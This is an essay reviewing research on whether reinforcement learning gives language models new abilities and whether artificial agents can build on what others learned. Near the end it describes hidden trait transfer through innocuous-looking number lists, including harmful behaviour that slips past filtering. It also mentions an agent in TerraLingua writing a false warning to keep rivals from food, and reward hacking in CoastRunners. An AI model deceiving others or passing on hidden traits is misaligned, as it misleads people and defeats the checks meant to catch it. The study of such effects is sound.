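A language model first learns from text that people wrote and then, in most cases, from RL. Trial and error is a real source of ability if RL teaches the model to do things that weren't in the text. But RL may only make the model better at using what it copied, in which case the ability came mostly from culture, through the people who wrote the text, as Henrich would expect. AlphaZero's results don't show which is true of language models, because AlphaZero learned without copying anyone.

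### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-Zero to see how far RL could take a base model without worked examples. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explain that they left the examples out because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They started with a base model called DeepSeek-V3 Base and repeated these steps:

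1. Pick 32 questions whose answers a program can check, in mathematics, coding or logic.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts at each question, giving its reasoning first and then its answer.
3. Reward an attempt for a correct answer, and also for keeping to the requested format. Nothing checks the reasoning.
4. Compare each attempt's reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question.
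5. Adjust the weights so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely.

The comparison gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Suppose only correctness counts and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that gets a question right 2% of the time produces at least one right answer in only about 28% of groups of 16.

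DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of this, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took its most common answer out of 16, it scored 86.7%. Its answers became much longer as it started to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to write "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step.

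The RL training included no examples of this behaviour, but the pretraining data contained a great deal of text by people who check their work. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which RL unlocks. They also trained the same base model on a few thousand worked examples, and it scored 59% on the AIME before any RL. A few thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the base model must have learned a lot of what it needed in pretraining. Some of those examples came from R1-Zero, though, so RL contributed to that result too.

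### Giving the base model more attempts

One way to find out what RL added is to let the base model try each problem many times. If it gets there eventually, RL may only have made a rare success common. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

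On a hypothetical test of ten problems, the base model solves each one with $p = 0.02$ per attempt. After RL, the model solves eight of them with $p = 0.6$ and never solves the other two. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 2% and the trained model 48%. With 256 attempts, the base model scores $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or about 99%, and the trained model scores 80%. The base model moves ahead at the 80th attempt.

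A crossing like this shows that the trained model has lost some ability, since it used to have a small chance of solving the last two problems and now has none. On the other eight it has become 30 times as reliable, which matters a lot to anyone who can't check 50 answers for the right one. But a crossing alone can't show that RL taught the model nothing new, because the curves give only totals. A model that learned to solve three problems and lost the ability to solve five would also fall behind.

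Lucky guessing could also produce a crossing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 0.1% chance of getting a given problem right on each attempt, but about a 23% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts and about a 64% chance in 1,024. If the base model in the example could narrow each problem down to 50 plausible answers and then guessed, it would score exactly as described without being able to solve any of the problems. A trained model that gives the same answer every time benefits far less from luck.

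### The crossings that Yue found

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared a range of open models before and after RL. In mathematics, coding and questions about images, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, success on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

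To rule out guessing, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. One set of school word problems included 25 that the base model got right in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and it had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On the AIME, it had done so for five out of six clear cases. These samples are small, but the coding results agree, and a program will almost never pass a whole set of tests by luck.

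Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A small model that learned from DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero's successor, did better than its base model at every $k$. So copying expanded what the model could do, while RL on a similar model didn't. Silver and Sutton would expect something close to the opposite. They could reply that DeepSeek-R1 had become stronger through RL, so the small model may have been copying things DeepSeek-R1 found by trial and error.

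### Are the crossings real?

The two curves come from the same problems and largely the same attempts at each $k$, so a crossing on a graph can easily be noise. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) developed a statistical test to check for this and applied it to nine published models. Only one crossing passed, narrowly, and none passed after correcting for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had relied on four of the nine models.

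Yang also found that the length limit on answers makes a big difference. Base models tend to give long, unfocused answers, and an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model was cut off in 30.6% of its attempts and the version with RL in 12.2%. The two models' scores didn't cross at that limit, but they did at 32,000 tokens.

For a cleaner test, Yang used 1,060 competition problems that weren't in the study's other tests or in the RL training data of one of the models. Each model had 128 attempts per problem, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The table shows how many percentage points each RL-trained model was ahead of the model it started from.

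| RL-trained model | Size (weights) | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The crossings for the two small models passed the statistical test, but neither of the larger models showed a reliable loss. Crossings therefore do happen with RL, but not always.

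Before RL, one model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 out of 128 attempts. After RL, it solved one 105 times and never solved the other. On average, RL made hard problems easier, and Yang traces the whole loss at high $k$ to the 2–3% of problems on which the model had settled on one wrong answer. It usually kept to that answer even when Yang started it off with thousands of tokens of correct reasoning. This looks like the agent in *CoastRunners* that kept circling the lagoon because it had found a source of reward and stopped exploring. This weakness of trial and error is different from an inability to learn anything new.

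### Training for longer

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change their result. Researchers at NVIDIA tested this in 2025 with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed on however many attempts it made. The largest gains were on tasks the starting model did badly at, such as logic puzzles.

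But ProRL stopped improving after thousands of steps and sometimes got worse, according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*. It is also one of the two models that crossed in Yang's test, so it got worse at competition mathematics even though it had improved elsewhere.

The experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which used controlled training data, offer a way to reconcile these results. RL raised pass@128 only if pretraining had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Competition mathematics is common on the internet, so a base model has already copied most of what RL could find. If that's right, Yue and colleagues tested for new abilities where RL was least likely to produce them.

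### Problems the base model never solves

It isn't clear what it means for a solution to be "already in" a base model. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would write almost any proof. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will get the whole solution right about once in a million attempts, as in the earlier example of 20 yes-or-no choices. If RL raises its success rate at each step to 97%, it will succeed 54% of the time. RL has only sharpened 20 things the model could already do, but for practical purposes it has given the model the ability to solve the problem.

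Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied a case like this in which they could see everything the model had learned. They invented rules for rewriting strings of letters and pretrained a small network on single applications of them. Then they used RL to train it to reduce a long string to one letter. They rewarded it only for ending on the right letter in the right format, and the answer had to fit into 256 tokens. On harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step solution was too long.

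On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL on only easier levels, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It did this by inventing shortcuts that were not in its pretraining data. From rules that turn *ae* into *c* and *bc* into *a*, for example, it learned to turn *bae* straight into *a*. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could confirm that the shortcuts were valid.

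They also trained a copy of the network to imitate its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first but then stopped improving. It also picked up many invalid shortcuts, because it imitated everything in a successful attempt, including the mistakes. RL makes a step less likely if it turns up more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so some of what RL learns seems to come from failures.

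The length limit could explain only part of the gap. The base model might have solved some of the hard problems with more room, but it solved just 10 of 16 problems on the easiest level, where the ordinary solution did fit. The result also held in a real language model, Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B. After learning shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits, it could find solutions in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 before.

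RL still needs a first success, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model never gets one on problems that would require it to learn something new. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found this in three small language models. Some versions could reliably carry out every step of a task but never combined the steps during training, and RL didn't help them. After a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps, the models sometimes succeeded, and RL then improved them a lot.

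I find this picture of RL fairly convincing. RL can combine steps the model already knows into procedures that nobody wrote down, as long as the model sometimes succeeds at something similar. If the model doesn't know the steps, it usually has to get them from another source, which for language models has mostly been human text.

### When random rewards work

A 2025 experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues seemed to undermine much of this research. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an earlier Alibaba model, using RL with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.

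Random rewards can't teach mathematics. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, explain that when errors are random, the useful signal shrinks to a share

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

of what it was, where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that get a reward and $\rho^-$ is the share of right answers that don't. With a coin toss both are 0.5 and $J$ is 0. RL can put up with a lot of noise short of that. In one of the studies they cover, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% for one with correct rewards.

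The best-supported explanation for the gain is that the model had been trained on the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. From this partial text, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems on a test released after the model. Random rewards also didn't improve Llama's MATH-500 score.

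Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in any model's training data. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement on these problems, but correct rewards raised the model's performance above the ceiling that the researchers had estimated for the base model.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation and finds the same pattern in a newer Qwen model, though not in Llama or the Allen Institute's OLMo models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests another mechanism. RL programs usually limit how much one update can change the model, and with random rewards this limit can make the model's answers less varied. A model that already tends toward the right answer would then give it more often. Both mechanisms could be at work, and the model doesn't learn anything from the reward in either case.

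These results give good reason to distrust any claim about RL that rests on Qwen models and old tests, but they also weaken the case against RL. A base model that has memorised an answer will produce it if sampled enough times, so memory raises its score at high $k$ and makes a crossing more likely. Yue and colleagues mostly used Qwen models. Yang's cleaner test included AIME problems from 2024, and Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also complete some of those from memory.

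### New mathematics

A model might have copied its solution to any test with a known answer, so a result that nobody had before is better evidence. The Indian Express reports that in June 2026 Sutton said generative AI is incapable of real discovery, because the models only imitate their training data and can't evaluate what they produce. In a July speech, Sutton added that language models have no goals and no reward, as 金 (2026) reports in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*.

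Two of DeepMind's systems help to test this, because their developers described how the systems made their discoveries. In 2022 AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero, looked for ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) in fewer steps. It started without any of the known methods and found one for 4 × 4 matrices that takes 47 multiplications in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. The previous best, from 1969, took 49. So a system can discover new mathematics by trial and error without human examples, at least when people have turned the problem into a game with a clear score.

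DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used a language model to write short programs. Another program scored them, and the best ones went back into the model's instructions as examples to improve on. After roughly a million programs, the system had found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, which anyone can check by going through the points. The previous record was 496. The model's weights never changed, so all of its ability to write plausible programs came from copying human code. The trial and error took place outside the model, in the choice of which programs to keep.

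FunSearch suggests that Sutton is partly right. A model that only imitates may have no good way of telling which of its ideas are new and correct, and in FunSearch a separate program judged them. But a proof checker or scoring program is easy to add, and a language model with one attached can discover things. Sutton could say that such a system learns from experience and so supports his view. That seems fair, but then his objection applies only to pretraining, and hardly anyone now uses a pretrained model without adding something to it.

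Checking whether a result is new can be harder than checking whether it's right. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found them in published papers that the person who maintains the list of problems didn't know about. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved another Erdős problem more or less by itself, and that, as far as anyone knew, no earlier paper contained the result. People first had to work out the problem's intended meaning. Gupta and Joshi warn more generally that a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended.

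Discovery also changes how much the crossings matter. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one correct proof and can discard the failures, so pass@k at a very large $k$ is the right measure. If Yue and colleagues were right in general, the base model would find just as many proofs as the RL-trained model, given enough attempts. RL could still help when attempts are limited. For an open problem, the base model's chance per attempt may be one in a billion, which is too low for the search to be practical. If RL raised it to one in ten thousand, the search would become feasible, whether or not the base model could already have produced the proof.

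### An experiment that would settle it

Qu proposes measuring, before RL begins, how often the base model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step when given that step separately. Researchers could combine this with full control over the pretraining text, which the Allen Institute's published data makes possible in principle. They would remove every text that uses a particular mathematical technique, pretrain a model on the rest, and collect a few thousand problems that seem to require the technique. A proof checker would judge the answers, so guessing wouldn't help. They would keep only the problems that the model failed 100,000 times in a row, so its chance of success on each would very probably be below 3 in 100,000.

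They would then train four copies of the model with the same amount of computing power. The first would get RL with correct rewards, starting with easier problems, and the second would get RL with random rewards. The third would be trained to imitate its own successes, and the fourth would be trained on human proofs that use the missing technique. If the first copy learned to solve the problems within a few attempts, and its proofs used the technique, then trial and error would have added an ability that the model neither copied nor had a realistic chance of finding by luck. If only the fourth copy succeeded, that would be strong evidence that trial and error sharpens copied abilities rather than adding new ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues have run a similar experiment with strings of letters. Doing it with real mathematics would mean paying for a new pretraining run for every technique removed,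 and nobody seems to have tried.

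## Whether artificial agents can learn from others and build on it

A language model that lacks the steps for a task usually gets them from human text, which doesn't change as the model learns. People can also learn from someone who is present. To do that, a machine has to copy another agent and remember what it copied after that agent leaves. Tomasello's ratchet also requires the machine to improve what it learned before passing it on. An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. It might follow an expert perfectly but be unable to do the task alone, or it might remember everything it copied but never improve on it.

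Researchers have mostly studied imitation, instruction and collaboration in machines separately. Hillier, Tan and Jiang surveyed this work in *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) and found successes with each but little research that combined them in one agent.

### Learning to follow an expert

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether RL agents will start learning from experts without any reward for doing so. Their agents moved around a grid with three identical-looking goal tiles and had to keep visiting the tiles in a particular order, which they couldn't see. The first tile an agent reached was worth 1 point. After that, the correct next tile was worth 1 point and a wrong one cost 1.5. An agent that guesses between the two remaining tiles can expect

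$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1.5) = -0.25$$

points, so a beginner does best to stop after the first tile. All the agents that trained alone ended up doing this.

Guessing is worthwhile for an expert, because three tiles allow only two orders and one guess shows which is right. Ndousse and colleagues produced experts by starting with a small penalty and gradually raising it. They then put beginners in the grid with experts, whose colour changed from red to blue as they scored. Beginners that used ordinary RL learned nothing from the experts and still stopped after one tile.

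Watching an expert brings a beginner no reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning has almost nothing to learn from. Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the beginners to predict what they would see next. To predict a scene with an expert in it, a beginner has to learn something about how experts behave, and it can learn from its prediction errors even when it earns no reward.

In most training runs with this addition, the beginners outscored the experts. The beginners waited while an expert guessed and took the penalties, then followed it once it had found the order. Like copying in Rogers's model, this strategy works only while someone else is still finding things out. It also depended on the design of the world, since agents that weren't penalized for guessing didn't learn to rely on experts. There were only five runs of each version, and some failed completely.

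The beginner agents had learned to use experts in general, not just to follow one route. In a maze they hadn't seen before, they followed an expert that knew the way. Agents trained to imitate recordings of the original experts did worse in new worlds than the experts themselves.

But the beginners also came to depend on the experts. After about 500,000 episodes, one agent was getting better with experts present and worse alone. When the researchers switched it to training alone three-quarters of the time, it kept both abilities, and it did better alone than agents that had always trained alone. It had learned a skill from experts that those agents hadn't found by trial and error.

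### Remembering after the expert has left

That agent kept its skill through many further episodes of training. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind worked on a different problem, remembering a demonstration from a minute ago. They built a three-dimensional version of the task with hills, obstacles and at least four goal spheres. The correct order of the spheres changed in every episode, and agents could follow it in either direction. With $n$ spheres, the chance of picking a correct order at random is $2/(n-1)!$, or one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

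To measure what an agent got from an expert, they compared its scores when the expert stayed for the whole episode ($A_{\text{full}}$), left halfway through ($A_{\text{half}}$) or never appeared ($A_{\text{solo}}$). If $E$ is the expert's own score, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

Suppose an agent scores nothing alone. If it matches the expert while following but stops when the expert leaves, it gets $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. If it continues just as well from memory, it gets 1. An agent that doesn't use the expert gets 0, however well it performs alone.

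Bhoopchand and colleagues found five things that the agent needed in training, and removed each in turn:

| Ingredient | Result without it |
|---|---|
| Memory of the episode so far | Scored 0 |
| An expert in the world | Scored 0, because the agent learned to avoid the spheres |
| An extra task of predicting where the expert is | Scored 0, because the agent treated the expert as background noise |
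| An expert that comes and goes at random | Learned less from the expert and remembered less of it |
| Worlds that gradually become more varied | Learned in simple worlds but not reliably in complex ones |

With the first four ingredients, an agent in a simple world learned in distinct stages. It learned to move around, then to follow the expert, and the measure rose to 0.75. When it began to remember the order, the measure approached 1. The measure then fell toward 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to work out the order by experiment and no longer needed the expert. It became slightly more efficient than the expert, a simple program that always went through the middle of each sphere although touching the edge was enough.

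Agents that trained without an expert never learned to experiment in this way. Those that trained with one found their first reward by copying the expert and could then learn by trial and error. This is better evidence for combining the two kinds of learning than for either alone.

In the final tests, a person controlled the expert in worlds new to the agent. The agent imitated the person within a single episode, although its training had included no human data. During training, however, its designers supplied expert programs to learn from and told the network where the expert was. They also made every lesson about the same kind of thing, an order in which to visit places, whereas a child watching a cook has to work out which of the cook's movements matter.

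### Generations of agents

An agent that outdoes its teacher is only one step of a ratchet, and Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tried to get many such improvements in a row. Their standard for success was demanding. If each of $G$ generations learns for $T$ steps, the last generation has to beat a single agent that learns for all $G \times T$ steps. Otherwise, the improvement over earlier generations could come from longer training alone.

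In one task, agents had to guess a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits. In one version, there were three possible digits, an agent had four trials, and each trial ended at the first mistake. An ideal learner alone would get only about three digits into the sequence on its fourth trial, on average. But if it first watched an agent that already knew three digits, it could use its own trials to learn the digits after those. The other tasks were to find goals on a grid in a long, non-repeating order and to plan a short route between cities without seeing where they all were.

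Cook and colleagues tried two kinds of generation. In one, an agent's lifetime is a single episode. The network's weights stay fixed during it, and the agent holds what it learns in its memory of the episode. The researchers first trained agents beside an "oracle" that could see the answer but made mistakes. Agents could see the oracle throughout the first trial, less in each later one and never in the last, so they had to learn to manage without it. In the test, the researchers removed the oracle, and each new generation could watch the previous one repeat its final trial.

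On new sequences and grids, successive generations improved and outperformed single agents with the same total experience. In the digit task, they also outperformed the oracle. In the route task, the single agent meant to learn over the longer lifetime made no real progress in training, so the comparison is only with an agent trained for one generation's worth of experience.

In ordinary imitation learning, better demonstrations give better results, but here the agents also had to learn when to stop imitating, so a more accurate oracle was not always better. If the oracle was nearly always right, agents learned to trust it and explored too little, so later generations had little to add, but if it was wrong too often, they didn't learn to copy. The best oracle for the grid was more accurate than the best one for the digits, probably because finding and following another agent is hard to learn.

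In the other kind of generation, a lifetime is a whole training run. Each generation starts with random weights and can watch the previous one while it trains, though less and less often as training goes on. The agents receive no reward for copying. In the digit task, a single handover was enough to beat an agent that had trained for as long as five generations. In the grid task, the generations beat an agent that had trained for as long as four generations. In the route task, they overtook the single agent after two generations but didn't improve much afterwards.

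Some of this advantage comes from starting with a new agent rather than from culture. An agent that trains for a long time tends to get stuck in habits it formed early, and a new agent has none. Cook and colleagues tested this by resetting part of a single agent's network during training, and this alone improved performance. Combining resets with generations helped more than either did alone, so the agents did seem to gain something from their predecessors. But each generation had between three and eight members, and in most of the experiments the researchers chose the best one for the next generation to watch. The comparison seems to count the experience of only one member per generation, which would bias it in favor of the generations.

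### A ratchet made of language models

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, built a similar process from four small language models with 1 to 4 billion weights each. They go through this loop:

1. A generator produces problems close to the limit of what the models can do.
2. Each model tries to solve them alone.
3. The other three models check every solution and discard it unless they all accept it.
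4. The models rank the accepted solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory.
5. Once 1,024 solutions have been accepted, the models train on the contents of the memory.

The last step changes the model's weights, so the model keeps what it gained, whereas the benefit of a debate between models normally ends with the conversation.

Over four tests, mostly of mathematics, the models' average score rose from 41.5% to 54.8%, with individual gains of 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points. Zhuang then removed parts of the loop. The average was 45.5% without the training step, 49.6% without the shared memory, and 37.8% without the checking. The last figure is lower than the models' starting average, so unchecked sharing did more harm than good.

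Unanimous checking is effective because a wrong solution has to get past every checker. Suppose each of three checkers accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. If they make their mistakes independently, all three will accept $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the correct solutions but only $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of the wrong ones. If they all make the same mistakes, they will still accept 30% of the wrong ones. The risk of shared mistakes is a good reason to use models from different developers, and Zhuang found that a mixed group improved faster than groups of similar models.

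The result is encouraging but leaves some doubt about how much the society contributed. The weakest model gained 15.8 points, compared with 12.9 under the best rival method, in which a model learns without peers. For the other three models, the society beat the best rival by between 3.4 and 6.5 points. Zhuang also supplied the whole loop, including a separate test that makes the problems easier when the models seem to be drifting from outside standards. All four models had also learned mathematics from human text before joining the society.

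### A world with written records

In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin placed 20 agents, all running on the same language model, in a simulated world with scarce food. An agent lived for at most 100 time steps and starved if it ran out of energy. It could move, talk to its neighbours, share or steal energy, and have offspring. It could also write text on objects, called artefacts, which others could read and edit after its death. The model's weights never changed, so anything that accumulated over the generations had to be in these texts.

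A second language model later analysed the logs and traced which artefacts had drawn on earlier ones. In one chain, notes about first meetings led to proposals for working together, then rules for sharing energy, and finally a detailed plan that included other agents' maps of food.

The researchers varied the conditions, with five runs of each:

| Condition | Average survival of the population (time steps) | Artefacts per agent |
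|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, little guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| No guidance beyond the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see their last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Artefacts that nobody can read | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents in the standard condition best combined survival with steady writing. Agents told to be creative wrote a lot, but their populations soon died out.

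The last row is the most informative, and its results are mixed. When agents could read artefacts, each wrote more of them and helped others more often, which suggests that the texts encouraged further writing and cooperation. But the populations that couldn't read survived longest. The researchers think reading burdened the agents' attention. Whatever the reason, the growing library doesn't seem to have helped its readers survive. It also contained false information. One agent warned in writing that food was sparse in the south, hoping to keep others away.

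*TerraLingua* is therefore evidence that texts can build on one another, but poor evidence that the agents became more capable. Researchers could test whether they did by giving one group of new agents the artefacts from step 200 of a long run and another group those from step 2,000, then comparing how much food each group finds. If the later artefacts didn't help more than the earlier ones, the texts written in between would have added no useful knowledge.

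### Farmers and cheaters

Usefulness is easier to judge in *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026). Agents started with random behaviour in a world with a nutritious but rare crop, a worthless weed that crowds it out, and a wild plant that is easy to gather but worth little. They could carry water and seeds and pull up plants. Over as many as a million episodes, groups of four learned to clear the weeds in summer and spread seeds and water in winter, without being shown how.

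The agents started farming only if wild food was scarce and they gave enough weight to later rewards. In reinforcement learning, a designer sets this weight with a discount factor, $\gamma$, and a reward that comes $t$ steps later counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. A year in this world takes 40 steps. With $\gamma = 0.999$, which the successful farmers had, next year's harvest counts for 96% of its value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it would count for only 1.5%, and weeding would seem pointless. Once farming was established, agents kept it up even after wild food became plentiful again.

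Farming failed to develop in groups of more than about five agents, because agents could eat the crop without helping to grow it. Hamon and colleagues then let agents with high rewards reproduce and removed those with low rewards. Each offspring started with its parent's trained network. This time farming spread, and the population grew to the researchers' limit of 32.

They describe this copying as a minimal form of social learning, but it is closer to inheritance. Unlike a human farmer's child, the offspring receives the complete skill at birth. It doesn't watch its parent, choose whom to copy or misunderstand anything. So the experiment shows that a useful practice can arise by trial and error and then spread through a population if copying is perfect, but not that agents could pass farming on by observation, which is the hard part for people. The designers also supplied the crop, the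 actions that farming needs and the rule for who reproduces.

### When copies of copies get worse

Copying errors can build up when language models learn from other models' output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to fine-tune the next model, and repeated this for several generations. The text got steadily worse, an effect they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare things disappear first, because the next model can't learn about something that the sample it is trained on happens to leave out.

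A toy case shows how this works. Take a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with variance $\sigma^2$. Draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 numbers from that one, and so on. The usual fit measures the spread of the numbers around their own average, which is always a little closer to them than the true average is. The fitted variance is therefore slightly too small, and its expected value is

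$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100}\right)\sigma^2.$$

A 1% loss per generation is hard to notice, but after 100 generations the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original. The standard statistical correction for this loss fixes only the average over many chains. Random errors still compound within each chain, and a typical chain still loses more than half its variance.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that this assumes each generation throws away the earlier data. In reality, old text mostly stays available when new text appears. In the toy case, suppose that each generation adds its 100 numbers to all the earlier ones, including the original 100, and fits the whole collection. Generation $i$ then loses only a share

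$$\frac{1}{100\,i^2}$$

of the variance. That is 1% in the first generation, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. These losses shrink so fast that the expected variance never falls below about 98.4% of the original. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit for a simple kind of statistical model, and found in experiments with text, images and molecules that keeping the old data prevented collapse. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found that keeping a tenth of the original data left only minor damage.

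Keeping the old data is a good answer to the prediction that AI systems will deteriorate if they are trained on their own output. But it only stops them from getting much worse. For knowledge to keep improving, some process also has to select the better outputs.

### What selection can and can't do

Suppose that in the toy case higher numbers are better, and each generation learns only from the top half of its samples. The average rises by about 0.8 standard deviations in one generation, but the variance falls to 36% of its previous value, about the same loss as in 100 generations of plain copying. Each later round starts with less variety and gains less, so the average never gets more than about two of the original standard deviations above where it started.

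So selection produces lasting progress only if new variation keeps appearing. Cook's agents got it from exploration, and Zhuang's models got it partly from new problems. The toy case also explains why an oracle that is too accurate can be harmful, since agents that only copy add no variation.

For social learning to lead to improvement, someone also has to decide what counts as better. Cox and Adams (2026), in *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, studied this with agents that had one artificial neuron each and could learn either of two hidden signals. Working alone, about 70% of them found the easier signal. When agents learned from random neighbours, they all ended up with the easier one, even if some had started with the other. Cox and Adams then made agents learn faster from teachers that were closer to the harder signal. If this preference was strong enough, one agent that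 knew the harder signal could spread it to 99 that didn't.

This shows how much depends on knowing whom to copy. But Cox and Adams had decided that the harder signal was the better one, and their rule measured how close each teacher was to that signal. Ndousse's colours and Cook's choice of the best agent also identified whom to copy. People often have much worse information, such as whether the cook's family seems healthy.

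### Traits that pass unnoticed

A model can also pass on traits that selection misses. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose owls about 12% of the time, and the trained copy more than 60%. In another experiment, the researchers used numbers from a model they had trained to behave badly. They filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but a model trained on the lists still sometimes gave violent or harmful answers to ordinary questions.

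The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and pupil had started from different models, which suggests that it depends on the two having the same weights. The instruction to love owls slightly changes the numbers that the teacher writes. When a pupil with the same weights learns to write such numbers, the small changes to its weights also seem to make it love owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a teacher that acquired its trait in a single small training step.

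Checking whether each solution is correct would reveal nothing wrong with such numbers. People also copy habits without noticing, but a child can't pick up a teacher's taste in animals from a list of numbers. An error could therefore spread through a population of models that share an origin, even if every text they exchange is accurate. Using unrelated models, as Zhuang did for other reasons, should reduce this risk but wouldn't remove it, because each model may still learn from its own earlier output.

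### Accumulation outside small worlds

Like FunSearch, the clearest successes outside small worlds have a reliable score for selecting solutions. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at DeepMind, used the same approach to improve job scheduling in Google's data centres. When DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, this improvement had been in use for more than a year and was recovering about 0.7% of Google's computing resources. These systems build on earlier discoveries and do useful work, but they accumulate solutions to one problem at a time, and people choose the problem and write the program that scores the answers.

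Knowledge also accumulates from one language model to the next, as when smaller models learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The abilities passed on this way are far more varied than those in any of the experiments with grids. However, developers control this process. They decide which model should teach, filter its output, mix in human text and test the result before anyone builds on it.

No published experiment seems to show a population of agents doing all this on its own in an open-ended setting, with each generation better than the last at tasks its designers hadn't chosen. Cook and colleagues come closest to a fair test of improvement over generations, but they used puzzles that take less than an hour to train on. *TerraLingua* has the most nearly open-ended setting but lacks a good measure of improvement. Agents can already copy, remember and vary what they have learned. The missing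 part is mainly judgement, because in nearly every success so far, people had decided in advance what would count as better.

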